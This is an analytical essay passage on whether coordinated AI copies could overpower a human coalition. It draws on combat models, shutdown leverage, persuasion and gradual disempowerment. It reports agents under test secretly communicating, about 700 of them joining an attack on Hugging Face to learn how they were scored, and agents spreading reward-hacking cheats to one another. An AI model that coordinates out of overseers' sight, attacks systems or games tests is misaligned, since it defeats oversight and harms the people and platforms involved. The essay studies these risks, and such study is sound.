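The incident that Cotra investigated is the most direct evidence on how well AI agents coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

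The agents free rode far less than the contest models predict. Cotra reports that they were often eager to take on part of a shared project, and that some risked failing their own tasks so the others could learn something. They also pressed each other to make such sacrifices. This case suggests that AI agents may join a coalition even when joining requires sacrifices that would deter self-interested people.

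Lack of contact limited the group's size much more than reluctance did. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, but most of the agents under test never found it (Don't Worry About the Vase, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026). OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were probably between 1% and 4% of the total.

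The share of copies that join has a large effect on the threshold. If only 2% of 300 million copies joined, six million copies would face the ten million people. With an exponent of 2, each copy would then need to be 2.8 times as strong as a person, instead of about a thousandth as strong if all the copies joined. Keeping the copies from communicating could help the human side more than a large increase in its own numbers, at least while they stayed isolated.

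Agents can also influence each other without any plan. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty automatic test that they could exploit to cheat. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Among agents that had seen only honest work, 4% cheated, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

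Labelling the cheat "rejected" didn't help much, since most agents still copied it. The behaviour also carried over to other tasks. Agents were later given a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

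Copying a cheat takes less coordination than a joint attack, because each agent can do it alone and benefit immediately. The experiments are therefore better evidence that bad behaviour can spread than that agents would make sacrifices to cooperate. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the models differed widely. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut, and that warnings from honest agents limited the spread. A group that includes some agents like these would be harder to turn against people than the average figures suggest.

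Neither case shows whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate, or whether agents that cheat on a test would also join an attack on people in general. Experiments that mix models from several developers could help answer the first question.

Comparable data on people would have to come from drills. Governments and companies could rehearse an emergency shutdown of a widely used AI system and record how long they took to agree and how many of them followed through. A slow response would matter because, as in the combat models, a coalition is much weaker when its members act at different times.

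### Electricity, persuasion and bargaining power

AI systems need electricity, chips, cooling and repairs, and people currently control the supply of all four. Lanchester's combat models do not include this kind of dependence of one side on the other. If people could cut off 90% of the computing power that hostile copies use, the strength each remaining copy would need to match the people opposing them would rise tenfold with an exponent of 1 and a hundredfold with an exponent of 2. The few thousand people who run the power stations and data centres those copies depend on may therefore affect the outcome more than millions of others.

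This advantage depends on people being able to withstand a shutdown. The more hospitals, banks and food suppliers rely on AI, the more harm a shutdown does and the less credible the threat of one becomes. The advantage would disappear if machines could maintain their own power supply and build their own chips. A useful estimate would therefore include how long essential services could run without AI and how long AI could run without people.

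An AI could also shrink the coalition by persuasion. If it convinced half of the ten million people to stay at home, the strength it needed would fall by half with an exponent of 1 and by three quarters with an exponent of 2. If that half changed sides instead, five million people would face five million others, and the AI would need no strength of its own to reach even odds. Cortés gained a similar advantage from his local allies. Tests of how much AI can change people's minds would help estimate the threshold only if they also measured whether people acted differently afterwards, and whether the persuasion still worked when others warned against it.

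People could also lose their power without any conflict. In what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and each replacement makes the economy a little less dependent on people. No AI has to seek power or coordinate with others for this to happen. For more than a century, workers have received about 60% of national income in the United States. If most of that went to the owners of AI systems instead, people would have less money to spend and less labor to withhold in a strike.

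Suppose the people who control the AI systems could gain 20% of national output by ignoring what workers want. If all workers can stop work, their threat to do so would prevent this if they produce 60% of output, but not if they produce only 10%. In the second case, they would fail Hume's condition however numerous and united they are, even if they had never been defeated in a conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same would happen to states. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one that needs their work and taxes. It could also use AI to influence culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people to organize. These changes would reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence the politicians and the public who might otherwise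 stop them.

One reply is that people have power that doesn't come from their work. Retired people, for example, vote, own property and often have considerable political influence. But they live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their position doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that no society has ever been in that situation, which also makes their argument hard to test. Early signs that a society is approaching that situation might include a fall in labour's share of income or in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

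### A threshold that capability could soon pass

Any estimate would also go out of date quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a single system starts out as strong as one person and that its strength doubles every 3.6 months, like the time horizon. It would match ten million people after 3.5 years if the exponent is 1/2, after 7 years if it is 1, and after 14 years if it is 2. The highest threshold is 32 billion times the lowest, but it would take only four times as long to reach. Faster growth or more copies would shorten all three periods.

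METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the few outside assessments of where AI stands now. The best guess in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers thought the models were probably safe mainly because their capabilities were still too limited, more than because of safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as the models improve. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed the company's evidence and did not test the models themselves.

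METR had access to much more private data for a second review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Crossing that threshold means that the company should take more care, but it does not show how close the models were to being able to defeat a human coalition.

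Researchers would have to repeat the team-size experiments and shutdown drills with each new generation of models. If strength did double every 3.6 months, an estimate that took a year to produce would describe systems a tenth as strong as those in use when it was published.
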